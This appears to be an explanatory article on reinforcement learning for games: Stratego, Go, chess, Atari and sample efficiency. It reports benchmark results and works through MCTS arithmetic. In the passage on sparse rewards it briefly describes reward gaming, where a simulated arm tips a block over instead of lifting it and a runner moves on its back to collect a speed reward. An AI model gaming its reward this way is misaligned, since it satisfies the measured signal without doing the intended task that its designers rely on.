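In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10-by-10 board and tries to capture the other's flag. When two pieces fight, both players see what they are, and usually the lower-ranked one is removed. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements of the hidden pieces. Some search methods for poker keep track of every possible private hand, which is feasible because Texas hold'em has only 1,326, but Stratego has too many possible arrangements for these methods to work.

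DeepMind's program DeepNash (2022) learned Stratego by self-play, with a penalty that discouraged extreme strategies. It played well but didn't reach the level of the best human players, despite several years of work and millions of dollars' worth of computing. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025), a preprint since published in *Nature*, describes Ataraxos, a program that did reach that level.

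Ataraxos has one network that arranges the pieces and another that chooses moves and predicts the result. Both learn by self-play from random weights. A penalty pulls the move policy towards picking a random piece and then a random legal move for it, and a bonus rewards variety in the arrangements. In the bluffing game, a penalty like the one on moves would keep the player from reaching "always" or "never". Each swing could then be smaller than the last until play settled, if the updates were small enough relative to the penalty's strength.

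But the penalty also makes play settle on a slightly wrong mixture. Sokota and colleagues therefore begin with a strong penalty and large updates for fast progress, then reduce both during training. When they weakened the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast but its play became predictable and often easy to exploit. The program didn't reach its full strength if they weakened the penalty too slowly.

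After this training, a third network, the belief network, learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player can see. Self-play provides the correct answers for training, since the program has access to both sides' pieces. During a match, Ataraxos uses the belief network to generate possible boards. It tries each candidate move on them, continues the game for 40 turns with the move network playing both sides, and averages the predicted results. It then makes one more policy update for the current decision only and draws its move from the new probabilities. With 1,000 continuations, this takes about 1.3 seconds per move.

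The search assumes that the opponent plays like Ataraxos, so it could be less accurate against a person with an unusual style. Sokota and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by randomly switching off parts of the belief network during training, which usually helps a network handle unfamiliar inputs.

Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him, could prepare between games and earned extra money for each win or draw. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship. These are strong results, but the poker programs described earlier also did well against experts despite having large weaknesses, and nobody can calculate how exploitable a full Stratego strategy is.

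Training Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars, about one five-hundredth of DeepNash's computing cost. Some of the saving came from a fast simulator, but Ataraxos also needed much less experience. The same methods produced programs that beat three leading players of Barrage, a shorter form of Stratego, and set new records among programs for two card games, Hanabi and *dou dizhu*.

### Generals.io and simpler self-play

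*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) tests how many of these techniques a fast strategy game needs. In Generals.io, players move armies around a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares and try to capture the enemy's general. They see only the squares near their own territory, and both players move every half-second. The program trained with PPO, playing only against its current version. It learned without human games, and its only rewards were for winning and losing.

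The program needed easier games at first, because random play almost never captures a distant general. The two generals started only two to six steps apart, and the distance grew as the program improved. Extra rewards also made early learning faster. In a separate test, the version that received them was ahead after a day by a margin equivalent to winning about 70% of games. After two days the margin had fallen to about 63%.

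The finished program came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public Generals.io site. It beat the two highest-rated human players 189 to 67 and 32 to 18. Generals.io is far simpler than Dota 2, but the result shows that not every game of this kind requires detailed rewards and training against older versions of the program, as OpenAI Five used.

### Which policy methods work best

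Straka and colleagues cite a benchmark study by Rudolph and colleagues in which carefully tuned policy gradients matched or outperformed more specialised methods for handling hidden information. Researchers therefore now mostly study the details of training.

Playing with a running average of the network's weights from recent training can improve results. In Generals.io, this average was weaker than the latest weights at first, but from the 4,000th round of training onwards it was stronger by the equivalent of winning about 59% of games. Averaging weights over a short period works better than averaging unrelated networks because the weights have changed little. Training on only the quarter of moves with the largest advantages, positive or negative, didn't improve learning per game, but it saved enough time to complete twice as many rounds in a day. It is less clear how best to reduce the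 penalty and update size. Sokota and colleagues found the schedule for the update size crucial, while Straka and colleagues got similar results from three different schedules, though they ran each only once.

GAE, PPO's usual estimate of the advantage, can be a problem when good play is random. Fan and Farina (2026) explain this in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* with matching pennies, in which the first player wins 1 if two hidden coins show the same side and loses 1 otherwise. If the second player chooses at random, heads and tails are equally good for the first player, so each has an advantage of 0. But with λ = 1, GAE gives heads an advantage of +1 or −1, depending on which side the second player chose. The average is right, but the noise remains even with a perfect value function.

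The method learns a value for each action and uses it to subtract the effect of the second player's particular choice, which leaves the correct result of 0. In medium-sized games, it lowered exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned alternatives. The benefit depends on accurate action values, because errors in them replace the noise the method removes.

Long games also make it hard to reach the situations where strategy matters. In *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) start some training games from positions in recorded play. This helped in small test games with artificial recordings, but it can teach the wrong strategy when information is hidden. In the bluffing game, if the recorded players bluffed too often, the opponent would meet too many weak pieces and learn to attack too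 much. Lanier and colleagues therefore add an input to the network that indicates whether a game began normally. The network can then learn skills from both kinds of game but keep a separate strategy for normal ones.

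## How networks guide tree search: Go and chess

In Go and chess, both players see the whole board, so a program can look ahead from the actual position, whereas Ataraxos must first estimate what the hidden pieces are. The obstacle is the number of possible continuations, which the strongest Go programs reduce with two kinds of network. A policy network cuts the breadth of the search by selecting the moves worth examining in each position, and a value network cuts the depth by scoring positions long before the game is over.

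Suppose a program looks eight turns ahead in Go. With 250 possible moves on each turn, it would have to examine 250⁸, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁹, positions. If a policy network narrowed each turn to five moves, there would be only 5⁸ = 390,625 positions, and a value network could score each one without playing on to the end. Real programs use a method called Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which looks further along promising lines than along poor ones instead of setting fixed limits like these.

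### The four steps of a simulation

Go programs used MCTS for about ten years before AlphaGo. To score a position, they ran many rollouts, which are fast, partly random games played from that position to the end, and counted how many each side won. Rollouts avoid having to judge an unfinished position, but the simulated players make so many mistakes that the scores are rough. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) compared AlphaGo with several of these programs. One of them, Pachi, ran 100,000 simulations per move and held a modest expert rank among amateurs.

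For each move a in a position s, the search tree stores three numbers. N(s,a) is how often the search has followed the move, Q(s,a) is the average result when it did, and P(s,a) is the probability that the policy network gives the move, called its prior. The program then repeats four steps, which together make up one simulation:

1. **Select.** Starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest score under the rule below. It does the same in the next position, and so on, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
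2. **Expand.** It adds this position to the tree, with an entry for each legal move. The policy network supplies the priors, and the counts start at 0.
3. **Evaluate.** The value network estimates the result from the new position, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win.
4. **Back up.** The program returns along the path it took, adds 1 to the count of each move and includes the new estimate in each average. It reverses the sign at every turn, because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

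The score in the first step is

Q(s,a) + c·P(s,a)·√N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

N(s) is the total number of visits to the position, and c is a constant that sets how widely the program explores. Q favours moves that have done well so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus, which starts high for moves with a high prior and shrinks as the program examines them. The bonus for a neglected move slowly grows, because N(s) keeps rising while N(s,a) stays the same.

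### Six visits by hand

Suppose a position has three candidate moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Let c be 1, let Q be 0 for a move without visits, and let N(s) start at 1 to count the visit in which the network first evaluated the position. Some programs don't count this visit. The results in the table are invented and show the value for the player choosing the move.

| Visit | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move followed | Result | New average for that move |
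|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.14 | B | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.17 | B | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 | B | 0 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.22 | A | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| 6 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.24 | B | 0.2 | 0.2 |

On the second visit, for example, A's score is −0.2 + 0.6 × √2 / 2 = 0.22, and B's is 0 + 0.3 × √2 / 1 = 0.42. The policy network gave A a higher prior than B, but the search has found better results after B and visited it four times. On the fifth visit, the program still returned to A because A's high prior had raised its bonus again. The program hasn't tried C yet, but C's score rises each time it visits another move.

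When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average, since a high average could come from one or two lucky estimates. A move gets many visits only if its average stays good while the program examines it.

The search can also choose a move with a very low prior. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, recalls the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo's developers put the chance that a human would play it at 1 in 10,000. With c = 5, AlphaGo's setting in an earlier match, an unvisited move with this prior has a bonus of only 0.05 after 10,000 visits to the position, but 0.5 after a million.

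### The search tree as a temporary table

The search tree is itself a table, with a separate entry for each move in each position it contains. A new result changes only the entries on the path that led to it. The tree stays small because it covers only positions near the current one. A search with 1,600 simulations adds at most 1,600 of the 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal Go positions to the tree. After the program and its opponent move, the program keeps the part of the tree that follows from their moves and discards the rest.

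A table for the whole of Go would contain no information about a position the first time the program reached it. In tree search, the network supplies a prior for every move and a value for every new position. The program therefore combines patterns shared by many positions, which are stored in the network, with search results for the current position, which are stored in the tree.

### AlphaGo

AlphaGo and its three main successors all use this kind of search, but each needed less from its designers than the one before.

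| Program | Human games | Hand-designed inputs | Networks | Rules given for the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Yes | Yes | Separate policy and value networks | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | No | No | One network with two outputs | Yes |
| AlphaZero (2018) | No | No | One network with two outputs | Yes |
| MuZero (2020) | No | No | Learned model of the game as well as policy and value | No |

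DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's policy network to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions from their games. The network chose the same move as the human 57% of the time. DeepMind then trained a copy of this network with policy gradients, in games against earlier versions of itself, until the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

The value network needed different data because it memorised the results when Silver and colleagues trained it on complete human games. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same final result, so the network could predict the result by recognising the game instead of evaluating the position. They then had the improved policy play 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on one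 position from each. The errors on training and new positions became nearly equal, at about 0.23.

AlphaGo also kept rollouts, and averaged their results with those of the value network. Silver and colleagues measured what each part contributed by removing it and rating the program on the Elo scale. On this scale, a player rated D points above an opponent should win a share of the games equal to

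1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A player rated 200 points higher than the opponent wins about 76% of games, and one rated 400 points higher wins about 91%. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten.

| Version of AlphaGo on one machine | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network without search | 1,517 |
| Search without the policy network | 2,077 |
| Search without rollouts | 2,177 |
| Search without the value network | 2,416 |
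| Search with all three | 2,890 |

Replacing the policy network with a simpler formula based on small patterns of stones hurt the search most. The search also worked better with the original policy network, trained on human moves, than with the copy improved by reinforcement learning, even though the copy played better. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because humans choose a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. Variety is useful in a search because the network only has to include the right move among its candidates, not rank it first.

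A larger version running on many machines beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. An improved version beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016.

### Search results as training targets

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. It also dropped the rollouts and replaced AlphaGo's two networks with one that outputs both move probabilities and a value. The network's only inputs are the locations of the stones in the last eight positions and whose turn it is. The designers still supplied the rules of Go and the fact that these rules stay the same when the board is rotated or reflected.

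The network starts with random weights, and the program plays against itself, running 1,600 simulations for every move. For each position it stores the share of visits that each move received, π, and later the result of the game, z, which is +1 or −1 for the player whose turn it was. Training then changes the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

v is the network's value for the position, and p(a) is its probability for move a. The first part is smallest when v matches the result, and the second when the probabilities match the shares of visits. The formula also includes a small penalty on large weights.

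In the worked example, A received two of the six visits, B four and C none, so the targets are 33%, 67% and 0%. The network had given the moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If training could change the score behind each probability independently, one gradient step with a learning rate of 1 would change them to about 47%, 44% and 9%. The next search from a similar position would start with better probabilities for choosing which moves to examine, and its results would become new targets.

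A search can only correct the network if it examines moves the network underrates. During self-play, the program therefore mixes random noise, with a weight of one quarter, into the priors of the current position. For the first 30 moves of each game, it also picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, which varies the positions.

Unlike DQN, the program doesn't use its own estimates as training targets for the value. Those estimates do affect the policy targets through the search, and nobody has proved that the process converges. But Silver and colleagues report that learning progressed smoothly, without the swings or forgetting that earlier work had suggested.

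After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Part of this improvement came from the network's design. When Silver and colleagues trained different network designs on the same games, a newer design with shortcuts between layers added over 600 Elo points, and combining policy and value in one network added about 600 more.

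They also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. Some things were harder to learn without human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only late in its training, although human beginners learn them early. AlphaGo had received the outcome of ladders as an input.

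### From Go to chess and Atari

AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, stopped using rotations and reflections of the board, which don't work in chess because pawns move in only one direction. To allow for draws, they also had the network estimate the expected result instead of the chance of winning. AlphaGo Zero had adopted a new network for self-play only if it won more than 55% of its games against the current best one, while AlphaZero kept updating a single network. AlphaZero used almost the same settings for all three games but trained a separate network for each.

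AlphaZero won 28 of 100 chess games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Critics objected that Stockfish had little memory and had to spend exactly one minute on each move. For the final version of the paper in 2018, DeepMind repeated the test under conditions closer to those of a tournament. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6.

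The match didn't show that MCTS is the best way to search in chess, because Stockfish was still using its hand-written scoring formula. The small network that later replaced the formula works with Stockfish's older kind of search.

MuZero dropped the need for given rules during the search. AlphaZero relies on a program that works out the position after each move, while MuZero learns three functions that together take its place:

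- One turns the board, or the last few screens of an Atari game, into a list of numbers.
- One takes such a list and an action, and predicts the next list and the immediate reward.
- One takes a list and predicts move probabilities and a value.

The search follows actions from one list to the next rather than between positions. In training, the program takes a short stretch of recorded play, feeds the recorded actions through the second function and compares its predictions with the actual rewards, the search results and the later values. The lists don't have to reproduce the screen, so the network can ignore details that don't affect the game.

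MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. It also achieved the best average scores at the time on 57 Atari games, but it scored nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Searching a learned model doesn't help much when the program has never found a reward for the model to predict.

### KataGo

DeepMind never released these programs, and the leading open-source descendant in Go is KataGo, which David Wu introduced in 2019 in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. Like AlphaZero, it learns from self-play with MCTS, but Wu put some knowledge of Go back in. The inputs mark ladders and groups with few empty points next to them. The network also predicts the final score and which player will own each point. The ownership of 361 points gives the network more to learn from than a single win or loss, because it shows where on the board things went well or badly.

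Wu also changed how KataGo divides its computing time during self-play. The value output learns from the results of games, so it benefits from many games with quick moves, while the policy output needs long searches because it learns from the search results. KataGo therefore runs a long search on about a quarter of its turns and trains the policy only on those turns. On the other turns it runs a short search to finish the game faster.

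A single KataGo network can play on different board sizes and under different rules. Many Go players use KataGo to analyse their games. It plays far better than any human under normal conditions, although specially trained opponents have beaten it.

### How much strength comes from search

Silver and colleagues also rated AlphaGo Zero's network without search after a longer training run of 40 days. In this test, the network played the move to which it assigned the highest probability.

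| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

The network alone was nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion using search on 176 graphics processors. Adding search raised the network's rating by 2,130 points. Taken literally, the rating formula makes the version with search a favorite by about 200,000 to 1 in a single game against the network alone. The gap is clearly very large, but nobody has played enough games to test those odds, and the estimate depends on results against programs of intermediate strength.

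Better networks didn't make search less useful in Go. In the 2016 tests, search and its additional components raised AlphaGo's rating by 1,373 points over its policy network alone. The comparison with AlphaGo Zero is loose because the two programs used different networks and hardware. It also covers only the use of search during play. AlphaGo Zero's network learned from search results throughout its training, so much of its strength without search also came from search.

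The gain is smaller in some other games. In DeepMind's tests of MuZero on Atari, scores improved only slightly with more simulations and stopped improving at around 100. The program also played well when it followed its policy network without looking ahead. DeepMind suggested that the network had already absorbed most of the benefit of search, and that errors in the learned model might limit the gain from longer searches.

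### Chess without search

In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network can play chess by itself. They had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, spending a twentieth of a second on each move. This produced about 15 billion examples and would have taken one processor 24 years. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's estimates. To play, the network scores each legal move once and picks the one with the highest score.

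The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but 2,299 against other programs. These ratings aren't directly comparable because humans and programs rarely play each other there. Programs are also better than humans at punishing tactical mistakes. The network was stronger than AlphaZero's network alone but weaker than AlphaZero with search.

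The network also had trouble finishing games. When several moves all had a winning chance close to 100%, its estimates didn't distinguish the ones that made progress, and it sometimes moved back and forth without winning. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to choose the move in such positions. The network's only input is the current board, so it also can't detect which moves would repeat an earlier position and allow a draw.

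Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, matched this strength with about one-thirtieth of the computation per move by changing how the network represents the relations between squares. Their network learned from games by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Both projects removed search from play, but their training data came from programs that search. The results show that a network can store much of what a search finds, at least in positions like those in its training data, but not that it could learn to play this well without training data from search.

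### What the network learns from search

A program with a better search wins more games, but its results don't show whether the network has learned from the search or the search is correcting the same mistakes every time. In *When Search Teaches Style*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects by adding tactical hints to the search and later removing them.

Researchers trained small AlphaZero-style programs for Go and for Gomoku, in which players try to get five stones in a row. In some training runs, a hand-written module detected urgent tactical moves, such as saving a group from capture, and directed the search towards them. The network never received the module's output, so it could learn from the hints only through the search results and the positions that came up in its games. The researchers measured how often each program found a forced defence after 40 rounds of training.

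| Training and test | Gomoku | Go |
|---|---|---|
| No hints in training or in the test | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Hints in training, none in the test | 26.3% | 33.8% |
| Hints in both | 100% | 99.6% |

The networks had learned something from the hints, but far less than the hints provided. The scores in the last row are near-perfect because the module restricted the search to moves known to be correct. The networks learned almost as much from a milder version, which only made urgent moves more likely, as from one that ruled out all other moves.

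All the programs still ran a search of 32 simulations during the test, so the middle row doesn't describe the networks alone. But in Go, the probability that the network itself gave to correct tactical moves rose from 0.3% to 24%, which the search during the test can't have caused. In Gomoku, this probability rose only from 2.5% to 3.4%, and the short search turned the small change into a larger difference in play.

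Most of the improvement disappeared when the shapes on the board were unfamiliar. In one Gomoku run, the program trained with hints found 17.3% of the defences in shapes like those it had trained on, while the program trained without hints found none. In new kinds of shape, the figures were 4.5% and 3.2%. With hints switched on for the test, both programs found 97% of these defences, because the module that supplies the hints applies its rules to any arrangement of stones.

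These were very weak players. The Go program had trained on only about 1,300 games, and a network with far more training might generalize better to new shapes. But the results suggest that search still adds so much to a trained network because it can work out the consequences of a move in positions unlike those the network trained on, where the network is less reliable.

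## How much experience these agents need

Deep reinforcement learning has a reputation for poor sample efficiency, meaning it needs a lot of experience to reach a given level of play. Whether it deserves this reputation depends on what it is compared with. A network usually needs more experience than a table does on a small problem, far less than a table does on a large game, and far more than a person does.

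### Compared with tables and people

Nothing in the three-square game is random, so a table can use a learning rate of 1 and replace each value with its target. If the program moves right twice in each of its first two games, Q(2,right) becomes 1 in the first game and Q(1,right) becomes 0.9 in the second, and both are correct. With its 2015 Atari settings, DQN would take 50,000 random actions to put some experience in its replay memory before it changed any weights. Random play takes six moves on average to finish this game, so that is about 8,300 games. Those settings don't suit such a small problem, but even a well-tuned network has to find weights that give all four values at once, whereas a table stores each one separately.

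Training can never fill a table for a large game. AlphaGo Zero's three-day training run of 4.9 million games covered at most about 700 million positions, a negligible share of those possible in Go.

People need much less experience than these agents. The professional tester in the DQN experiments practised each Atari game for about two hours. DQN trained on 200 million frames of each game, which is 38 days of play at 60 frames per second. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) points out that even then, DQN's median score across 57 games was below the human level. Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, reached that level after 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play.

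But the tester already had knowledge from outside the game. A person who has never played a particular game still expects ladders to be climbable, keys to open doors and spikes to hurt. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) redrew a simple game so that such knowledge no longer helped, and the time people needed to finish it rose from about 2 minutes to more than 20. DQN had no such knowledge before its 38 days of play, so comparing that figure with the tester's two hours of practice leaves out what the tester had learned earlier.

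### Training totals

The table converts each program's experience into playing time at human speed, using an assumed ten minutes per game for backgammon and an hour per game for Go, chess and Stratego. The Atari figures are for one game because those programs learn each game separately.

| Program | Experience | Time at human speed | Hardware for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon 2.1 | 1.5 million games | 29 years | One workstation |
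| DQN (2015) | 200 million frames | 38 days | One graphics processor |
| Agent57 | Nearly 80 billion frames | 42 years | Many processors in parallel |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 4.9 million games | 560 years | 64 graphics processors for the updates alone |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 29 million games | 3,300 years | Not stated |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million games | 5,000 years | 5,064 TPUs for 9 hours |
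| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million games | 2,400 years | 5,064 TPUs for 34 hours |
| OpenAI Five | About 500 million games (estimate) | 45,000 years | 770 petaflop/s-days |
| Ataraxos | 163 million games | 19,000 years | 16 H100s for 7 days, then 4 for 4 days |

TPUs are Google's chips for neural networks, and H100s are graphics processors that Nvidia introduced in 2022. A petaflop/s-day is the work a computer does in one day at 10¹⁵ calculations per second. Agent57, a DeepMind program from 2020, was the first to beat the human average on all 57 Atari games. The 45,000 years for OpenAI Five come from OpenAI (2019), and dividing that time by 45 minutes per game gives the number of games.

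Computing power grew faster than the amount of experience agents used. Tech Monitor reported that TD-Gammon's workstation could play about 300,000 games a month, so 1.5 million games would have taken five months. Ataraxos played more than 100 times that number in a week.

Ataraxos also played almost eight times as many games as AlphaZero did in Go, but it probably needed less computation. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before every move of self-play, or about 2.5 trillion simulations over 21 million games of 150 moves. Ataraxos chose its training moves directly from the network, without searching, and made 208 billion of them. The number of games therefore leaves out most of the simulated play in programs that search during training.

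Sokota and colleagues spent a few thousand dollars on training Ataraxos, which is consistent with the roughly 3,000 hours of H100 time it used. If those processors had run at their advertised top speed throughout, they would have done less than 130 petaflop/s-days of work, about a sixth of OpenAI Five's total. Newer chips and the fast simulator made each game cheap, and Ataraxos also needed less experience than DeepNash, which played about 30 times as many games and trained on about 100 times as many examples. Ataraxos still needed 163 million games, which would take a person playing ten a day about 45,000 years.

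These totals are what the developers used, which was sometimes more than they needed. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four of its nine hours of training. Berner and colleagues later trained a stronger Dota 2 network from scratch with 150 petaflop/s-days of computation, a fifth of the original total. But extra experience did help OpenAI Five. It had played for about 10,000 years when it lost to professionals in August 2018, and for 45,000 by the time it beat the world champions. The later version won 99.9% of its games against the earlier one, though OpenAI cautions that both played on a newer edition of the game, which favoured the later version.

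### Why learning takes so long

These agents need so much experience partly because gradient steps are small. If each update closes 1% of the remaining gap between an estimate and its target, closing 99% of the original gap takes 459 updates, compared with seven for a table with a learning rate of 0.5. Larger steps would be risky because states share weights, so a correction for one state can spoil the estimates for others, as in the simplified *Pong* example. Small steps let the network average over many states and many lucky or unlucky results.

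Rewards also carry little information. A win or a loss is at most one bit, so the results of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games contain no more than about 600 kilobytes. The program learned much more from its searches, which gave it a training target for every move. A program without search has to work out from the results alone which of its moves were good.

If rewards are rare, the program may not find any. Designers can add rewards for partial progress, but the program may then learn something other than the intended task. Irpan describes a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack one block on another. Its reward for lifting depended on the height of the block's bottom face, so it learned to tip the block over instead of picking it up.

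Most of these programs also explore by acting at random. DQN's final rate of random moves is 10%, so in a game with 18 actions it randomly picks any particular action once in 180 decisions on average. If a reward requires ten actions in a row that the program currently rates below others, the chance of taking all ten is 1 in 180¹⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻²³. A person who sees a ladder can climb it deliberately instead of relying on random moves.

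Random exploration can also leave a program stuck with a poor habit. In Irpan's example, a simulated two-legged runner rewarded for speed learned to push itself along on its back. He guesses that it first found that falling forward was better than standing still, then that a backflip earned slightly more. By then, moving while upside down was easier to learn than getting up and running.

A program that starts with random weights and receives images must also learn to recognize objects. DQN must learn from pixels that the same ball appears in successive images, which a person knows before the game starts. But this can't be the main reason these programs need so much experience in every game, because OpenAI Five received positions and health as numbers and still needed 45,000 years of play. Programs that control simulated robots usually receive the position and speed of each joint directly,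 and Irpan reports that they need between 100,000 and 10 million steps.

The targets in Q-learning and the opponents in self-play keep changing, so old experience becomes less useful. In Berner and colleagues' tests, learning slowed significantly when the data came from a network about eight versions old, which is a delay of a few minutes in a ten-month training run.

### Getting more from the same experience

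An obvious remedy is to train on each experience more often. The 2015 version of DQN made one update with 32 stored experiences after every four actions, so it used each experience about eight times. BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"), a 2023 descendant of DQN by Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, makes eight updates per action and uses each experience about 256 times.

That much repetition can make a network memorise its few experiences or lose the ability to learn from new ones. BBF therefore regularly resets the network's last layers to random weights and moves the weights of its earlier layers halfway towards random values. BBF keeps its replay memory, so the network can relearn quickly. BBF also uses a much larger network than DQN does, although earlier programs with little data had struggled to train such large networks.

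Berner and colleagues found that reusing each piece of data eight times when training OpenAI Five could prevent it from learning to play competently. Each additional update moves the policy further from the one that produced the data. This is a bigger problem for PPO, which OpenAI Five uses, than for Q-learning, whose target uses the estimated value of the best next action, whichever action the program took next.

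Training only on selected data can help PPO and similar methods. Like the Generals.io program, Ataraxos trained only on the moves with the largest estimated advantages. This cut the time per round of training by a factor of about 2.5 and, unlike in Generals.io, also improved learning per game. Sokota and colleagues say this result needs further investigation.

Another remedy is to learn a model of the game and practise inside it. A program that already has a perfect model may not need training. Irpan notes that ordinary Monte Carlo tree search easily outperforms DQN on Atari games if the search can try out moves in the simulator. The comparison is unfair because DQN can't look ahead, but it shows how much of DQN's training compensates for the lack of a model.

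### Two hours of Atari

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test that gives a program about as much practice as the human tester had. The program may take 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, so the limit is 400,000 frames, or 1 hour and 51 minutes of play, per game. Scores use the same scale as DQN's results, with the human tester at 100%.

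| Program | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| SimPLe (2019) | 44% | 14% |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 194% | 109% |
| BBF (2023) | 225% | 92% |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | 243% | 129% |
| DreamerV3 (2025) | 125% | 49% |

SimPLe, the program from the 2019 paper, learned to predict the next screen and practised on its own predictions. EfficientZero is based on MuZero, which trains its model to match only rewards, search results and values. EfficientZero also trains the model so that the list of numbers it predicts after an action matches the list that the network computes from the actual next screen. Every frame then provides a detailed target, even when the player scores no points. EfficientZero also predicts the total reward over several steps instead of the exact moment of each reward, and it uses new searches to update the targets for old experience. It came close to DQN's performance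 with one five-hundredth of the data.

BBF achieved a similar result without a model of the game, so learning from little data doesn't require one. How BBF compares with the human tester depends on which average is used. Its mean score is 225% of the tester's, raised by a few games with very high scores, while its median is 92%. The headline claim that it plays at a human level is based on a third average of about 105%, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results.

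DreamerV3 is weaker on this test, but Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues designed it to work on many kinds of task without adjustment. Their 2025 paper, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, applies it with the same settings to more than 150 tasks, from Atari to simulated robots. DreamerV3 learns a compact model of its surroundings and then trains its policy on short sequences of steps predicted by that model, so it needs real experience mainly to improve the model.

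Hafner and colleagues' most difficult test was to find a diamond in *Minecraft*, a game in which players dig for materials and build tools in a randomly generated world. A player needs wood for the first tools, then stone, then iron, before digging for diamonds. DreamerV3 learned to do this without human examples in 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play. Skilled people need 20 minutes or more to find one. The program received a reward for each of 12 stages along the way, and the researchers made blocks easier to break, because a policy that acts partly at random rarely holds down one button long enough to break one.

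The two-hour scores cover only 26 games. Kaiser and colleagues chose games that existing methods could already learn and left out *Montezuma's Revenge*, so the scores don't show that programs learn Atari games in general as fast as people do. Agent57 beat the human average on all 57 games in the full set by adding rewards for reaching unfamiliar screens and by learning when to explore, but it needed nearly 80 billion frames. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) reduced this to 390 million, which is still 75 days of play and almost 1,000 times the allowance in the two-hour test. Researchers have also spent years adjusting their methods on these same games, and the totals don't include that experience.

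### Models that bring experience from elsewhere

A program can also begin a new game with knowledge from other sources, as a person does. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests how well this works. Players receive no instructions and have to find out what the actions do and what the goal is, but people can solve all of the games. The score depends on how many actions a program needs compared with human players, so a program gains little by trying everything.

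The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best general-purpose AI model scored only about 0.5% at the release. These models learn mainly from large collections of text and images. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30%, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%. GPT-6 Astra got that score with the foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, which is the same for every developer's model. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The way a program keeps track of what it has already tried therefore greatly affects how many actions it needs.

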